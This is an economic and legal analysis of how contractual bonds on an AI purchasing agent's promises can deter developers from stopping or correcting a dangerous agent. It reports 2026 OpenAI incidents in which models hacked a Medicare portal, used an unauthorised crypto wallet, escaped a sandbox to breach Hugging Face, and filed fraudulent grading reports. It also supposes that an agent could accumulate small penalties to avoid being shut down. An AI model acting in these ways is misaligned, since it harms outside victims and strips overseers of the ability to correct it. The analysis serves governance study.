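One way to protect the toolmaker is to make its consent a condition of returning the bond after a release. To agree, the toolmaker would want at least $1.5 million and the supplier at least $1 million. The $2.5 million total is more than the release is worth to the developer, so the orders continue. If the developer's gain exceeded $2.5 million, and the bond were large enough to stop it from cancelling anyway, all three could agree to a release. Giving a veto to the party that bears the loss therefore blocks harmful releases and allows the others.

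A stranger's veto is much weaker. Davis considers a contract that requires a large payment to a third party if the two sides change it. Here, that might be $3 million to a charity. A release creates only $1 million of joint gain, so the developer and supplier won't pay $3 million for one. But they can offer the charity $100,000 to waive its right, and tell it that it will get nothing otherwise. The charity does best to accept. Schelling suggested that a third party that specialises in this work might refuse, to protect a reputation for never renegotiating.

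Davis's own solution is a trustee acting for a large group, such as the members of a local business association, all of whom must agree to any change in the contract. Persuading them all would cost too much, and any one of them could hold out for more money. Davis found no evidence that anyone uses this arrangement, and thought the most likely reason was that very few firms would benefit from contracts they cannot change. A contract term banning changes doesn't work, because English and American courts generally let the two sides agree to drop it.

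### Provoked and false claims

A supplier that receives the whole bond may prefer an override to a year of orders. With an 80 per cent chance of collecting, it gains on average from an override whenever the bond exceeds $1.25 million, which is its $1 million loss divided by 0.8. Deterring the developer takes more than $2.5 million, so any bond large enough to do that also rewards the supplier for an override. If the supplier receives the whole bond, this happens whenever the developer's gain exceeds the supplier's loss. A single sum can deter the developer without tempting the supplier only when the supplier's loss is larger.

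The supplier could cause an override in several ways. It could send messages that make the purchasing agent behave as if an intruder had taken control, so that the developer shuts the agent down. It could also act through the agent, by tricking it into skipping an order or offering it something that serves its goals. The records would then show a breach that the developer never chose.

A false claim is better still for the supplier, because the orders continue. Suppose that spending $300,000 on doctored records raises the chance that an honest developer loses its bond from 5 to 30 per cent. On a $3 million bond, that brings the supplier an extra $750,000 on average, or $450,000 after the cost of the records. The doctored records also weaken the deterrent, because overriding now raises the developer's risk of forfeiture by only 50 percentage points. The bond would have to exceed $4 million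 to deter overriding, and a larger bond makes false claims more profitable.

Sending the money to a charity doesn't rule this out, since the supplier could make the false claim in return for a share. Baliga and Sjöström argue that a well-designed contract can defeat such side deals. Suppose the builder secretly agrees with the third party to trigger a fine on the architect, and the third party promises to share the money. Because the original hearing is private, the third party can later deny that it received anything, and whoever judges the side deal can't check whether it did. The builder may therefore never receive its share, so it has no reason to lie.

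The argument assumes that the conspirators have no better means of enforcing agreements than the original three had. A public blockchain would remove the privacy the argument depends on, since anyone could see the forfeiture. A second program could then forward the supplier's share automatically.

An older safeguard is a hostage, ideally something that the giver values and the holder does not. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) treats hostages as a support for trade. In his account, credible commitments involve reciprocal acts to safeguard a relationship, mostly where someone has made a specialised investment that is hard to reverse. The supplier's tooling is such an investment. The developer could reciprocate by depositing the only copy of its agent's accumulated records and settings, worth $3 million to the developer and nothing to a parts maker.

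The supplier would gain nothing by keeping them, but it could sell them back to the developer. If the two sides split the difference, the developer would pay a ransom of $1.5 million, which is less than the $2 million it gains by cancelling. The supplier would again profit from an override, by $500,000. A hostage therefore has the same weakness as money that the contract destroys.

A reciprocal deposit from the supplier looks more useful. If an arbitrator has a 40 per cent chance of exposing the doctored records, a $1.2 million deposit that the supplier forfeits if they are exposed would cost it $480,000 on average. That is slightly more than the $450,000 it would net from the false claim.

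### Splitting the payment

The contract can also separate what the developer pays from what the supplier receives. Polinsky and Che modelled this for accident lawsuits in *Decoupling Liability* (1991). Victims sue when the award exceeds their legal costs, so larger awards bring more suits. Raising the defendant's payment while lowering the victim's award can reduce the number of suits and keep the defendant just as careful. Several American states already split punitive damages between plaintiffs and public funds. Plaintiffs kept 67 per cent in Colorado, 40 in Florida and, in some cases, 25 in Iowa.

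In the example, the contract could send $1 million of the bond to the supplier and $2 million elsewhere. The developer's expected loss would stay at $2.4 million. After an override, the supplier would expect to collect $800,000, which would leave it $200,000 worse off than if the override had not happened. It would therefore have no reason to provoke an override, but still have a good reason to report one. The doctored records that cost $300,000 would now bring in only $250,000.

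The split can affect the chance of collection, because people fight harder when more is at stake. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2002) challenges Polinsky and Che's conclusion on these grounds. A developer with $3 million at risk will probably spend more on lawyers than a supplier hoping for $1 million. If the extra spending cut the chance of collection to 60 per cent, the developer's expected loss would fall to $1.8 million and cancelling would be profitable.

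Private settlements are a bigger problem. After an override, the supplier would drop its claim for anything above $800,000, and the developer would pay up to $2.4 million to settle it. Polinsky and Che note that if the defendant makes the final offer, settlements fall at the low end and deter less. The developer would then pay about $800,000 and keep $1.2 million of its gain. If the supplier makes the final demand instead, the developer pays $2.4 million and is still deterred, but the supplier again profits from provoking an override. To prevent both outcomes, the contract has to bar the supplier from waiving the other recipient's $2 million, and that recipient needs its own access to the order records.

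The developer should also be indifferent to whoever receives the $2 million. If it values a dollar given to its favourite charity at 30 cents, forfeiting the bond effectively costs it $2.4 million, or $1.92 million on average, which is just low enough to make cancelling worthwhile.

### Penalties that keep out cheaper suppliers

A competitor that later offers the buyer a lower price is also outside the contract. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that a buyer and a seller can use stipulated damages (liquidated damages or a penalty clause) to take profit from such a competitor. The damages may also keep out competitors more efficient than the seller.

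Landeo and Spier (2015) give a numerical example in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*. A buyer values a good at 1,600, and the existing seller can make it for 1,300. A newcomer's cost is 100 with a probability of three quarters and 600 otherwise, and only the newcomer knows which cost it has.

The seller offers a price of 1,300, with damages of 1,000 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer will then switch only if the newcomer charges 300 or less. A newcomer with costs of 100 can do that, so the seller collects 1,000 when such a newcomer appears, or 750 on average. Damages of 500 would also let in a newcomer with costs of 600, but would earn the seller only 500. The seller therefore chooses 1,000 and shuts out the newcomer with costs of 600, which could have made the good for less than half the seller's cost. A seller that knew the newcomer's costs were 600 would lower the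 damages to 500 and shut nobody out.

Renegotiation changes the result. Suppose the newcomer with costs of 600 offers the good for 1,100. If the buyer stays, the seller earns nothing, because it makes and sells the good for 1,300. If the seller instead cuts the damages to 100, the buyer switches and saves 100, and the seller earns 100. In theory, a newcomer that expects this has no reason to drop its price to 300, but sellers in Landeo and Spier's experiment still extracted money when renegotiation was possible.

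Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, showed that renegotiation alone removes Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result can return when the contract must also protect an investment specific to the deal. The two sides then set damages too high from society's point of view if the newcomer has market power, but choose efficient damages if competition already holds the newcomer's price down. The supplier's tooling is an investment of this kind. If it makes the parts cheaper to produce, a newcomer has to beat that lower cost before a release benefits both sides, so a penalty that encourages more tooling also makes it harder for the newcomer to compete.

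In the model of *Exclusive dealing in decentralized markets* (2017), a penalty that takes rivals' profits can do some good. It makes rivals less likely to enter the market, which also hurts the buyer and seller who hoped to share those profits. They therefore choose a penalty only when too many rivals would otherwise enter.

Paying $2 million of the bond to someone else gives the supplier less reason to use the bond this way, because the supplier would receive less of what the rival gives up. But the rival still has to offer savings greater than the whole forfeiture, unless the developer can obtain a release. A third party that can veto releases could therefore shut out a cheaper source that the supplier alone would have let in for a fee.

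## Theory: when a penalty blocks an override that safety requires

A bond that deters the developer from dropping the supplier for a cheaper source also penalizes it for stopping a dangerous agent. Suppose that in June the developer finds its purchasing agent breaking into shipping companies' computers to get delivery slots for the supplier's parts. If the agent continues until the end of the year, it will do $8 million of damage (H) to those companies and their customers. The developer expects to pay for only a quarter of that, $2 million, because many victims will never trace the damage to it. Stopping the agent ends the orders and forfeits the $3 million bond, so a developer that considers only money leaves the agent running.

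An override would save outsiders $8 million and cost the supplier $1 million. The bond doesn't change that comparison, because someone else receives whatever the developer forfeits. Society therefore gains from an override whenever the harm prevented (H) exceeds the supplier's loss (L). But the developer counts only its own share of the harm (a) against the bond it would forfeit (D), so it overrides only when aH > D, or H > D/a. With a $3 million bond and a quarter share, it overrides only to prevent harms above $12 million. It doesn't prevent harms between $1 million and $12 million, although preventing them would be worth more than it costs.

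The share a includes legal liability, lost customers and the weight the company's managers give to other people's losses. A decent manager would probably stop the break-ins anyway, but the bond makes that decision $3 million more expensive.

### Open and concealed overrides

A developer that cancels for profit will try to hide it, so the supplier collects the $3 million bond 80 per cent of the time, or $2.4 million on average. A developer that announces it has stopped a dangerous agent admits the override and pays the full $3 million. If it blamed a server fault instead, it would save $600,000 on average and would stop the agent for harms above $9.6 million, but other companies using the same model would not learn of the danger.

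Poor detection widens the gap. The smallest bond that deters an opportunistic override is G/q, so the smallest harm that would lead the developer to override is G/(qa). If the supplier collects 80 per cent of the time, that harm is $10 million. At 50 per cent, the bond has to be $4 million and the harm $16 million. This makes it dangerous to spend less on checks and rely on an enormous bond instead. With a 1 per cent chance of collection and a $200 million bond, the developer would let its agent do $800 million of damage before it would pay to stop the agent.

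The developer needs a bigger bond, such as the earlier $7.5 million or $17.3 million, to deter it from cancelling when the gain would be unusually large. The table shows the level of harm above which the developer would openly override the agent for safety.

| Bond | Developer bears 5 per cent of the harm | Developer bears 25 per cent | Developer bears all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $60 million | $12 million | $3 million |
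| $7.5 million | $150 million | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| $17.3 million | $346 million | $69 million | $17.3 million |

Each of these bonds exceeds the supplier's $1 million loss, so even a developer that bears all the harm allows some damage it should prevent.

In practice the developer seldom knows the harm in advance. Suppose the agent is behaving oddly, with a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage and a 90 per cent chance of causing none. The expected harm is $5 million, five times the supplier's loss, but the developer would bear only $1.25 million of it, so the developer waits. Stopping the agent is worthwhile for society once the chance of damage passes 2 per cent, but the developer won't stop it until the chance passes 24 per cent, and by then some of the damage may have happened.

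The developer could ask the supplier for a release, as it could when it wanted a cheaper source. The supplier needs at least $1 million, so a release is possible for any harm above $4 million, including the $8 million of break-ins. But the break-ins continue while they negotiate, and a supplier that senses an emergency will ask for more. If the toolmaker must also consent, the two together need $2.5 million, and a release is possible only for harms above $10 million. Giving outsiders a veto to protect them from commercial releases can therefore leave other outsiders exposed to a dangerous agent.

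### Efficient breach

Lawyers have a standard argument for letting people break contracts if they pay damages. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't. In the 1970s, American scholars of law and economics developed this into the theory of efficient breach. Under this theory, people who must compensate the other side for its whole loss will break a contract only when they gain more than the other side loses. They are then better off even after paying, and the other side is no worse off.

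By this standard, the developer should drop the supplier for the cheaper source, because switching gains the developer $2 million and costs the supplier $1 million. Damages of $1.25 million, collected 80 per cent of the time, would compensate the supplier on average and let the developer go ahead. The $3 million bond prevents this breach unless the two sides agree on a release.

The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann attacked the theory of efficient breach in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989). He argued that the same logic would excuse someone who takes another person's property, sells it for more than it is worth to the owner and pays the owner its value. In his view, someone who wants to get out of a contract should have to buy a release. That is a good argument for a large bond when the developer wants to override its agent because a cheaper source has turned up. It has less force when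 the agent is breaking into computers, because the developer has no profit from the override to share and little time to bargain.

Efficient breach doesn't give the right answer for safety overrides either. The theory assumes that whoever breaks the contract receives the whole benefit, but most of the benefit of stopping a dangerous agent goes to outsiders. If the developer pays the supplier's full $1 million loss for an open override, it still acts only on harms above $4 million. It would choose correctly if it paid the same share (a) of the supplier's loss (L) as it bears of the harm (H), which is $250,000 here, because aH exceeds aL exactly when H exceeds L.

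Someone else has to cover the other $750,000, or the supplier has to absorb it. Leaving some of the loss with the supplier gives it a reason to ask how safe the agent is before buying the tooling. Shavell showed in 1980 that a party sure of full compensation invests too heavily in a contract, because it loses nothing if the contract fails.

The right price for a safety override is therefore $250,000, but deterring an opportunistic override takes more than $2.5 million, so no fixed sum suits both cases.

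### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 suggest that developers have to stop their agents often enough for this conflict to matter. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of models doing things their developers had not authorised. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

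In June, OpenAI asked an internal test model to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, the model ran commands on the portal, took internal files and login credentials, and left files of its own. OpenAI said its models had taken no records about individual patients. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing old training runs and told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it later apologised for the access and for its own response.

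Another case looks more like the purchasing agent. On 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money for a payment its task required. Forlini reports that the model described the funds as "effectively abandoned" in its written reasoning. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

The most expensive intervention followed an attack in July, when OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the evaluations on 19 July. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI accepted "significant cost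 and delays to frontier research". The newsletter thezvi quotes a report that training of one upcoming model, Astra, stopped for two weeks.

OpenAI also made later interventions easier. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that new monitoring lets staff step in immediately and stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A bond works against this rule because it gives staff a reason to want more proof before they stop.

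OpenAI's models were in training or under test when these incidents happened, and the published accounts mention no bond or penalty attached to the models' work. So the incidents are evidence that stopping an agent can be urgent and expensive, but not that a penalty has ever delayed it. Evidence that penalties delay protective action comes from other fields where people must pay compensation for taking it.

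The Hugging Face case also suggests that keeping penalties for overrides low is not enough to ensure safety. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and models reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what these observations meant, and the evaluations resumed. They lacked information, and removing a penalty would not have supplied it. But a large forfeiture would have given people with an ambiguous warning another reason to wait.

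### Promises that shield an agent from correction

Each bonded promise makes an agent more expensive for its developer to correct. If the purchasing agent makes the same promise to ten suppliers, each with its own $3 million bond, shutting the agent down costs the developer $30 million. The developer will then tolerate up to $120 million of harm before shutting it down. Society would be better off stopping the agent once the harm exceeds the suppliers' combined loss of $10 million. Each further promise raises the developer's threshold by $12 million but the socially optimal threshold by only $1 million.

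Sharing one bond among the ten suppliers helps only a little. The bond must still exceed $25 million to deter the developer from overriding all ten promises for profit. With a bond that large, the developer would tolerate $100 million of harm rather than override.

When stopping the agent costs the developer more than it could lose by leaving the agent running, no harm is large enough to give it a financial reason to act. If lawsuits are the developer's only cost from the harm and it has $20 million apart from the bonds, it can lose at most $20 million by leaving the agent running. Stopping the agent costs $30 million.

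An agent could, without intending to, build up enough penalties to deter an override. A purchasing agent trained to close deals will offer bonds because suppliers like them. An agent that had learned to avoid interruption could do the same on purpose, and it would need no money of its own, only authority to pledge the developer's. It could keep each promise too small to attract attention. A thousand orders with $5,000 penalties add up to $5 million, and a developer that reviews its contracts once a month might find that many new ones. None of the incidents above took this form, but Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

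A developer with money in escrow can still shut the agent down, but it may be unwilling to do so if it would forfeit enough money.

The penalty does much less to deter shutting down the purchasing agent if a clerk or an older model can place the remaining orders, because the shutdown then costs only as much as the replacement. Contracts should therefore promise the supplier its orders without specifying which agent will place them. This doesn't help when the promised act is itself harmful, or when nothing else can do the agent's work.

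### Taking the gain instead of a fixed sum

A developer that overrides its agent to switch to a cheaper source saves $2 million, while one that overrides it to stop the break-ins makes no such saving. If the contract takes back whatever the developer saved by overriding, it penalises only the first developer, without anyone having to judge motives.

Returning the saving would still leave the developer $400,000 ahead on average, because the supplier collects only 80 per cent of the time. Adding a bond slightly above $500,000, the sum given by Becker and Stigler's formula, removes that profit. An open safety override then costs about $500,000, and the developer acts on harms above about $2 million instead of $12 million. Mixed motives also cause less trouble, because if the agent is dangerous and a cheaper source exists, the developer can stop the agent, buy from the cheaper source and hand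 over the saving.

The developer's gain is hard to measure. The supplier doesn't know what the developer pays elsewhere, and the developer can route its purchases through an affiliate. If the developer retrains the agent, the benefits may be spread across its whole business. The contract also has to exclude avoided losses from the gain. A developer that stops the break-ins avoids $2 million of its own losses, and if that counted as a gain, the clause would penalise the overrides it is meant to exempt.

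### Penalising cancellation but not a pause

The contract could let the developer stop its agent without penalty for, say, 14 days, and forfeit the bond only if the orders don't resume. If the developer suspected a 10 per cent chance of $50 million in damage, it could stop the agent at once and investigate. If the danger turned out to be real, its share of the damage would be $12.5 million, so it would cancel and forfeit the $3 million bond. If the alarm was false, the supplier would have lost two weeks.

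This removes the cost of acting on a suspicion, but the developer still bears only a quarter of the harm. If the investigation confirms that the break-ins will do $8 million of damage, cancelling still costs the developer $3 million, while restarting the agent costs it only $2 million, its share of the damage. The developer may also pause the agent when nothing is wrong. If the cheaper source would save it $2 million over nine months, each two-week pause is worth about $100,000. The contract can discourage unnecessary pauses by limiting the number of paused days and requiring the developer to make up missed orders.

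A pause can also turn into a cancellation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its guidance for companies that build on its models, describes a system that can stop a customer's agent when its reasoning or actions look suspicious. OpenAI's interface has no general way to resume a conversation stopped like this, and stopping it does not undo what the agent has already done. A purchasing agent could be stopped after paying for a shipment but before booking its delivery. Investigations can also outlast a fixed allowance, such as one of 14 days. On 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI began stopping its evaluations, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

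### Capping total exposure

Capping the total a developer can forfeit over one agent also limits how strongly the penalty protects that agent from being overridden. If the developer bears a quarter of the harm, the cap can be no more than $5 million to ensure that it will override the agent to prevent any harm above $20 million.

The same cap limits deterrence. With an 80 per cent chance of collection, a $5 million penalty cannot deter an override that gains the developer more than $4 million, the gain from dropping two of the ten suppliers. A low cap is safer for outsiders but gives suppliers less protection, and suppliers need to know about the cap before they invest. The cap also has to cover every agent that runs on the same model. Otherwise the developer could make $5 million of promises for each agent, and retraining the model would break them all.

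### Waiving the penalty after a finding of danger

The developer could also stop the agent immediately, leave the bond in escrow and ask an independent panel to return it. If the panel recognises 90 per cent of genuine dangers, an open safety override costs the developer $300,000 on average, and the developer will stop the agent to prevent harms above $1.2 million. That is close to the $1 million above which stopping the agent benefits society. A government order to stop the agent would be an easier case, because the developer would not have chosen it.

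The main risk is pretexts. A developer that wants the cheaper source could shut the agent down, claim it was dangerous and ask for its bond back. With a $2 million gain and a $3 million bond, the developer comes out ahead on average if the panel believes the pretext more than a third of the time. Developers will rarely lack evidence to cite. OpenAI notes that a flag from its monitoring does not establish that the agent disobeyed instructions and that the system can flag legitimate activity, so almost any busy agent may have a few flags on file. Automated evidence can also be fraudulent. Forlini reports that in an incident on 6 October, an OpenAI model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

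A stricter panel would catch more pretexts, but it would also discourage early action. If it returned the bond only when the danger proved real, a developer that acted on a 10 per cent chance of danger would expect to lose about $2.7 million, more than twice its share of the expected harm. The panel should therefore ask whether the warning was serious when the developer acted. A dishonest developer could meet that standard more easily, so it works best if developers also have to give up any saving from the override. They would then gain nothing from a successful pretext, provided someone can measure the saving.

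### Repaying safety overrides from a common fund

Developers could pay into a fund that covers most of the cost of safety overrides. In the purchasing agent example, the developer would pay the supplier $250,000, the sum at which the developer makes the right choice, and the fund would pay the other $750,000. If 2 per cent of such contracts ended in a safety override each year, the fund would need $15,000 a year per contract, far less than the $180,000 annual cost of tying up a $3 million bond.

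The fund should cover only the supplier's $1 million loss, not the full $3 million bond. A supplier that received the whole bond would profit from tricking the agent into looking dangerous, and a developer with only $250,000 at risk would have little reason to investigate. Someone must also decide which overrides qualify for the fund, so it has the same problem with pretexts as the panel.

The fund would also have problems common in insurance. Careful developers would subsidize careless ones. The fund could charge more to developers with a record of overrides, but the higher charges would penalize the next safety override. A flaw in one widely used model could also force hundreds of developers to stop their agents in the same week, and a fund built for scattered claims would run out of money.

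### Raising the developer's share of the harm

If the law made the developer pay for more of the damage its agent does, the developer would have a stronger reason to stop the agent. With the same $3 million bond, raising the developer's share from 25 to 75 per cent lowers the harm it tolerates from $12 million to $4 million. Liability would also encourage the developer to test the agent properly before making any promises, which none of the other remedies does directly.

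Full liability leaves a gap between $1 million and $3 million. Closing it would take damages of three times the harm, which could make developers too cautious in other decisions. A company with few assets would still ignore any damages beyond what it could pay.

Liability also depends on victims learning what happened. The Australian agencies heard about the June intrusions in September because OpenAI told them. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would have more reason to stop its agent, but also more reason not to tell the victims.

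## Law: which penalties, guarantees and policies hold up

### What the developer owes by default

If the developer cancels and the supplier sues, a court must first decide whether the purchasing agent's promise binds the developer, since software can't be a party to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. Agency law holds a company to deals within the authority it gave its representative, and to deals it led the other side to believe the representative could make. A developer that advertises its agent as able to sign year-long contracts can't rely on a private instruction limiting the agent to one-month contracts, unless the supplier knew about it.

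In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was for careless misinformation, so the case doesn't settle when an agent's promise forms a contract, but a developer trying to deny responsibility for its purchasing agent would have to argue something similar.

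The promise may also bind a company other than the developer. If a retailer licenses the agent and uses it to buy parts, the supplier's contract is normally with the retailer. If the developer withdraws the model, it has broken no promise to the supplier, so the supplier could sue the developer only on a ground that is harder to prove, such as deliberate interference with the retailer's contract. A bond signed by the developer gives the supplier a direct claim against the developer.

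Suppose the contract does bind the developer. English and American courts award the supplier what it would have had if the orders had continued, minus what it saves or could reasonably earn by using its tooling for someone else. The developer's reason for cancelling rarely affects the award, which here is $1 million (L). With an 80 per cent chance that the supplier collects, the developer expects to pay $800,000 and keep $1.2 million of its gain.

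French law is harder on deliberate breaches. In the English translation published by the French Ministry of Justice, the Civil Code limits damages to losses the parties could have foreseen, except for a breach involving "gross or dishonest fault". The translators explain that such fault includes deliberate non-performance. The supplier might therefore recover more of its loss, but it still has no claim to the developer's $2 million gain (G).

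A French court can also order the developer to resume its purchases. A developer acting in good faith can resist the order if the cost is manifestly out of proportion to the supplier's interest. A developer that stopped its agent because of a real danger could try that argument, but one that had found a cheaper source would struggle to show good faith. English courts ordinarily refuse to order performance when damages would be adequate.

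### American law: a sum tied to the loss

The parties can agree on a larger sum in advance, but American law limits its size. Section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of case law that courts often follow, requires the sum to be reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. Parts are goods, so the Uniform Commercial Code also applies. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Liquidation or Limitation of Damages; Deposits* (2014), sets a similar test and makes an unreasonably large sum void.

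A penalty must exceed $2.5 million to deter the developer. That figure is based on the developer's gain, but under both American rules, whether a penalty clause is enforceable depends on the supplier's loss. A $3 million clause would therefore probably fail, leaving the supplier with ordinary damages of $1 million. Posting a bond doesn't help. Section 356 makes a bond unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss, so the supplier would again collect $1 million.

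A lawful sum can still deter the developer from cancelling for a smaller gain. If the cheaper source saved it only $700,000, a $1 million clause with an 80 per cent chance of collection would be enough, because the expected payment would be $800,000. American law thus leaves the developer free to cancel when it would gain much more than the supplier would lose, as the theory of efficient breach recommends. Calleros (2004) argued that American courts should instead enforce freely negotiated penalties to the extent that they let the two sides maximise their combined benefit.

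The New York Court of Appeals refused to enforce a bond resembling the developer's under the penalty rule in *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* (1974). Builders had finished six apartment buildings and still had to build six more. To get the city's permission for people to occupy the first six, they posted a $100,000 bond and agreed to pay $200 for each day the rest were late, up to the bond amount. After more than 500 days of delay, the city claimed the full $100,000 from the builders and their surety.

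The city cited extra inspections, lost taxes and a breach of its height limits. The court found the first two unlikely to be substantial and noted that the city's most serious disappointments were not financial. It treated the bond as a penalty and refused to enforce it. No statute authorised the bond, and the city's public purpose was not enough without one, although the court said it would undoubtedly have upheld a penalty authorised by statute. A legislature could therefore authorise override bonds that private parties cannot create by contract.

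Because "anticipated" loss counts, the supplier could perhaps justify $1.5 million even though the eventual loss was $1 million, if it records at signing that it might also lose trained staff and other customers after a cancellation. An honest estimate is unlikely to reach $3 million.

In American law, a later Restatement, on restitution, lets a court take the profit from a deliberate breach when damages would not adequately protect the other side. This remedy resembles the clause that takes back whatever the developer saved by overriding the agent. But a parts maker that wanted the orders only for the money will find it hard to show that damages are inadequate.

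### England and France: more room, less certainty

The English rule against penalties began with bonds. People were using them to secure promises by the early sixteenth century, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). A bond obliged someone to pay a fixed sum unless they did what they had promised, so the holder could claim far more than they had lost without proving any loss. The Court of Chancery began to stop holders from collecting more than their actual damages, interest and costs, and statutes of 1696 and 1705 brought similar relief into the ordinary courts.

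The modern English test is more generous. A clause is a penalty if it burdens the party in breach out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the other party has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, and a clause isn't invalid merely because it is meant to deter. But the other party has no proper interest in simply punishing a breach, and in a straightforward damages clause its interest will rarely extend beyond compensation.

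The UK Supreme Court decided two cases together and upheld the disputed clauses in both. In one, Makdessi had agreed to sell part of an advertising group for up to $147.5 million, and stood to lose later instalments if he competed with it. In the other, a motorist owed £85 for overstaying a two-hour limit in a car park. According to the New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court*, the judges compared the £85 with the interests of both the parking company and the landowner it served.

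A supplier could argue that it needs the orders themselves, to keep its factory running and its workforce together. If both sides had good lawyers and similar bargaining power, an English court starts from a strong presumption that they were the best judges of the sum. A large AI developer will also struggle to present itself as the weaker party. Even so, $3 million is three times the loss, and if an English court decides the clause is a penalty, it strikes out the whole clause and leaves the supplier with ordinary damages.

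The developer will weigh those two outcomes. With an 80 per cent chance of collection, a $3 million clause deters the developer only if it believes a court is more than 75 per cent likely to uphold the clause. For a $7.5 million clause, that threshold falls to 23 per cent, but a court is less likely to uphold the larger sum.

An online marketplace might have a better case than a single supplier. In a 1915 case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, Dunlop could claim £5 for each tyre or tube that a dealer sold below the list price. One such sale cost Dunlop almost nothing, but widespread undercutting threatened its distribution system. A marketplace where many agents trade could similarly argue that every unpunished override makes traders less willing to rely on the other agents.

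French courts enforce an agreed penalty unless it is "manifestly excessive or derisory", in which case they may reduce or increase it. The parties can't exclude this power. A French judge may leave a $3 million penalty above the $1 million loss, but nobody can predict by how much. The penalty no longer deters the developer if the judge cuts it below $2.5 million.

The judge can also reduce the penalty for partial performance. If the developer cancels after three months of a year's orders, a proportionate cut would leave a penalty of $2.25 million. Its expected cost would be $1.8 million, slightly too little to deter the developer from cancelling for a $2 million opportunity. Unless the breach is permanent, the supplier must give the developer notice to perform before the penalty is owed, so a developer could usually pause its agent briefly without owing it.

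| Form of the $3 million stake | What the supplier can probably claim | Developer's average loss from cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| American damages clause | $1 million, because the clause fails | $800,000 |
| American bond | $1 million, the enforceable part | $800,000 |
| English damages clause | $3 million if valid, otherwise $1 million | $2.4 million or $800,000 |
| French penalty | $3 million, or less if a judge reduces it | $2.4 million or less |

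French law has scattered remedies meant to deter and punish, yet *Punishment and Private Law* describes a proliferation of "profitable wrongs", which leave the wrongdoer with a gain even after compensating the victim. The *French Case Note on the Penalty Clause Decisions* suggests that the 2015 ruling may bring English law closer to French law while further restricting judges' power to intervene.

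### Termination fees, deposits and bank guarantees

The developer and supplier can try to avoid the penalty rule by writing the contract so that cancelling isn't a breach. Instead of promising a year of orders, the developer could promise either to keep ordering or to pay $3 million to stop. In English law, a payment that doesn't depend on a breach can't be a penalty. The UK Supreme Court mentions fees for repaying a loan early, and oil and gas contracts under which the buyer must take the fuel or pay anyway. Courts look at a contract's substance, so renaming the penalty won't work if the developer still has a duty to order all year.

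The fee is less reliably enforceable in Australia and the United States. In 2012, Australia's highest court extended its penalty rule to payments triggered by something other than a breach, so such a payment may be enforceable only up to the amount that compensates the other side. American courts can treat a supposed choice between performing and paying as a disguised penalty. The fee also weakens the agent's promise, because the agent can truthfully say only that the developer will order or pay, not that the orders will last all year.

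A supplier that holds a deposit may still have to return some or all of it. If a buyer defaults under a New York contract with no valid damages clause, the seller can withhold delivery and keep 20 per cent of the contract's value or $500, whichever is smaller, plus any loss it proves. A supplier that held $3 million and proved a loss of about $1 million would have to return about $2 million. The Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses* describes *Kuish*, a California ruling on a house sale in which the seller resold for more after prices rose. Because the seller had lost nothing, a nonrefundable deposit would have been a penalty. A supplier that quickly found a customer willing to pay more could face the same result.

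English courts can also treat a forfeited deposit as a penalty. They make an exception for the customary 10 per cent deposit on land, but the judges in a Jamaican case refused to extend it to a 25 per cent deposit. An obligation to hand over property can also be a penalty, so if the developer deposits its agent's records as a hostage, the supplier may not be able to keep them.

Bank guarantees shift the burden of suing from the supplier to the developer. Under an on-demand guarantee or a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the supplier once the supplier presents specified documents, such as a signed statement that the orders have stopped. The bank pays without investigating the dispute, then recovers the money from the developer. Courts generally block payment only for clear fraud, so the supplier's chance of initially being paid is close to 100 per cent.

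The recipient of a guarantee payment may not keep all of it. English courts generally let the party whose bank has paid recover anything above the actual loss, and an American developer could argue that the excess was a penalty. Suppose the bank pays $3 million at once and a court returns $2 million three years later, without interest. If the developer can earn 10 per cent a year, that refund is worth about $1.5 million on the day it cancels, so cancelling costs it about $1.5 million, which is still less than its gain. The guarantee deters this developer only if it thinks its chance of recovering the excess is below about two thirds.

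A blockchain program that forfeits a deposit automatically works similarly. It pays the supplier first, but a court can still order the supplier to return the excess if the developer can identify and sue it.

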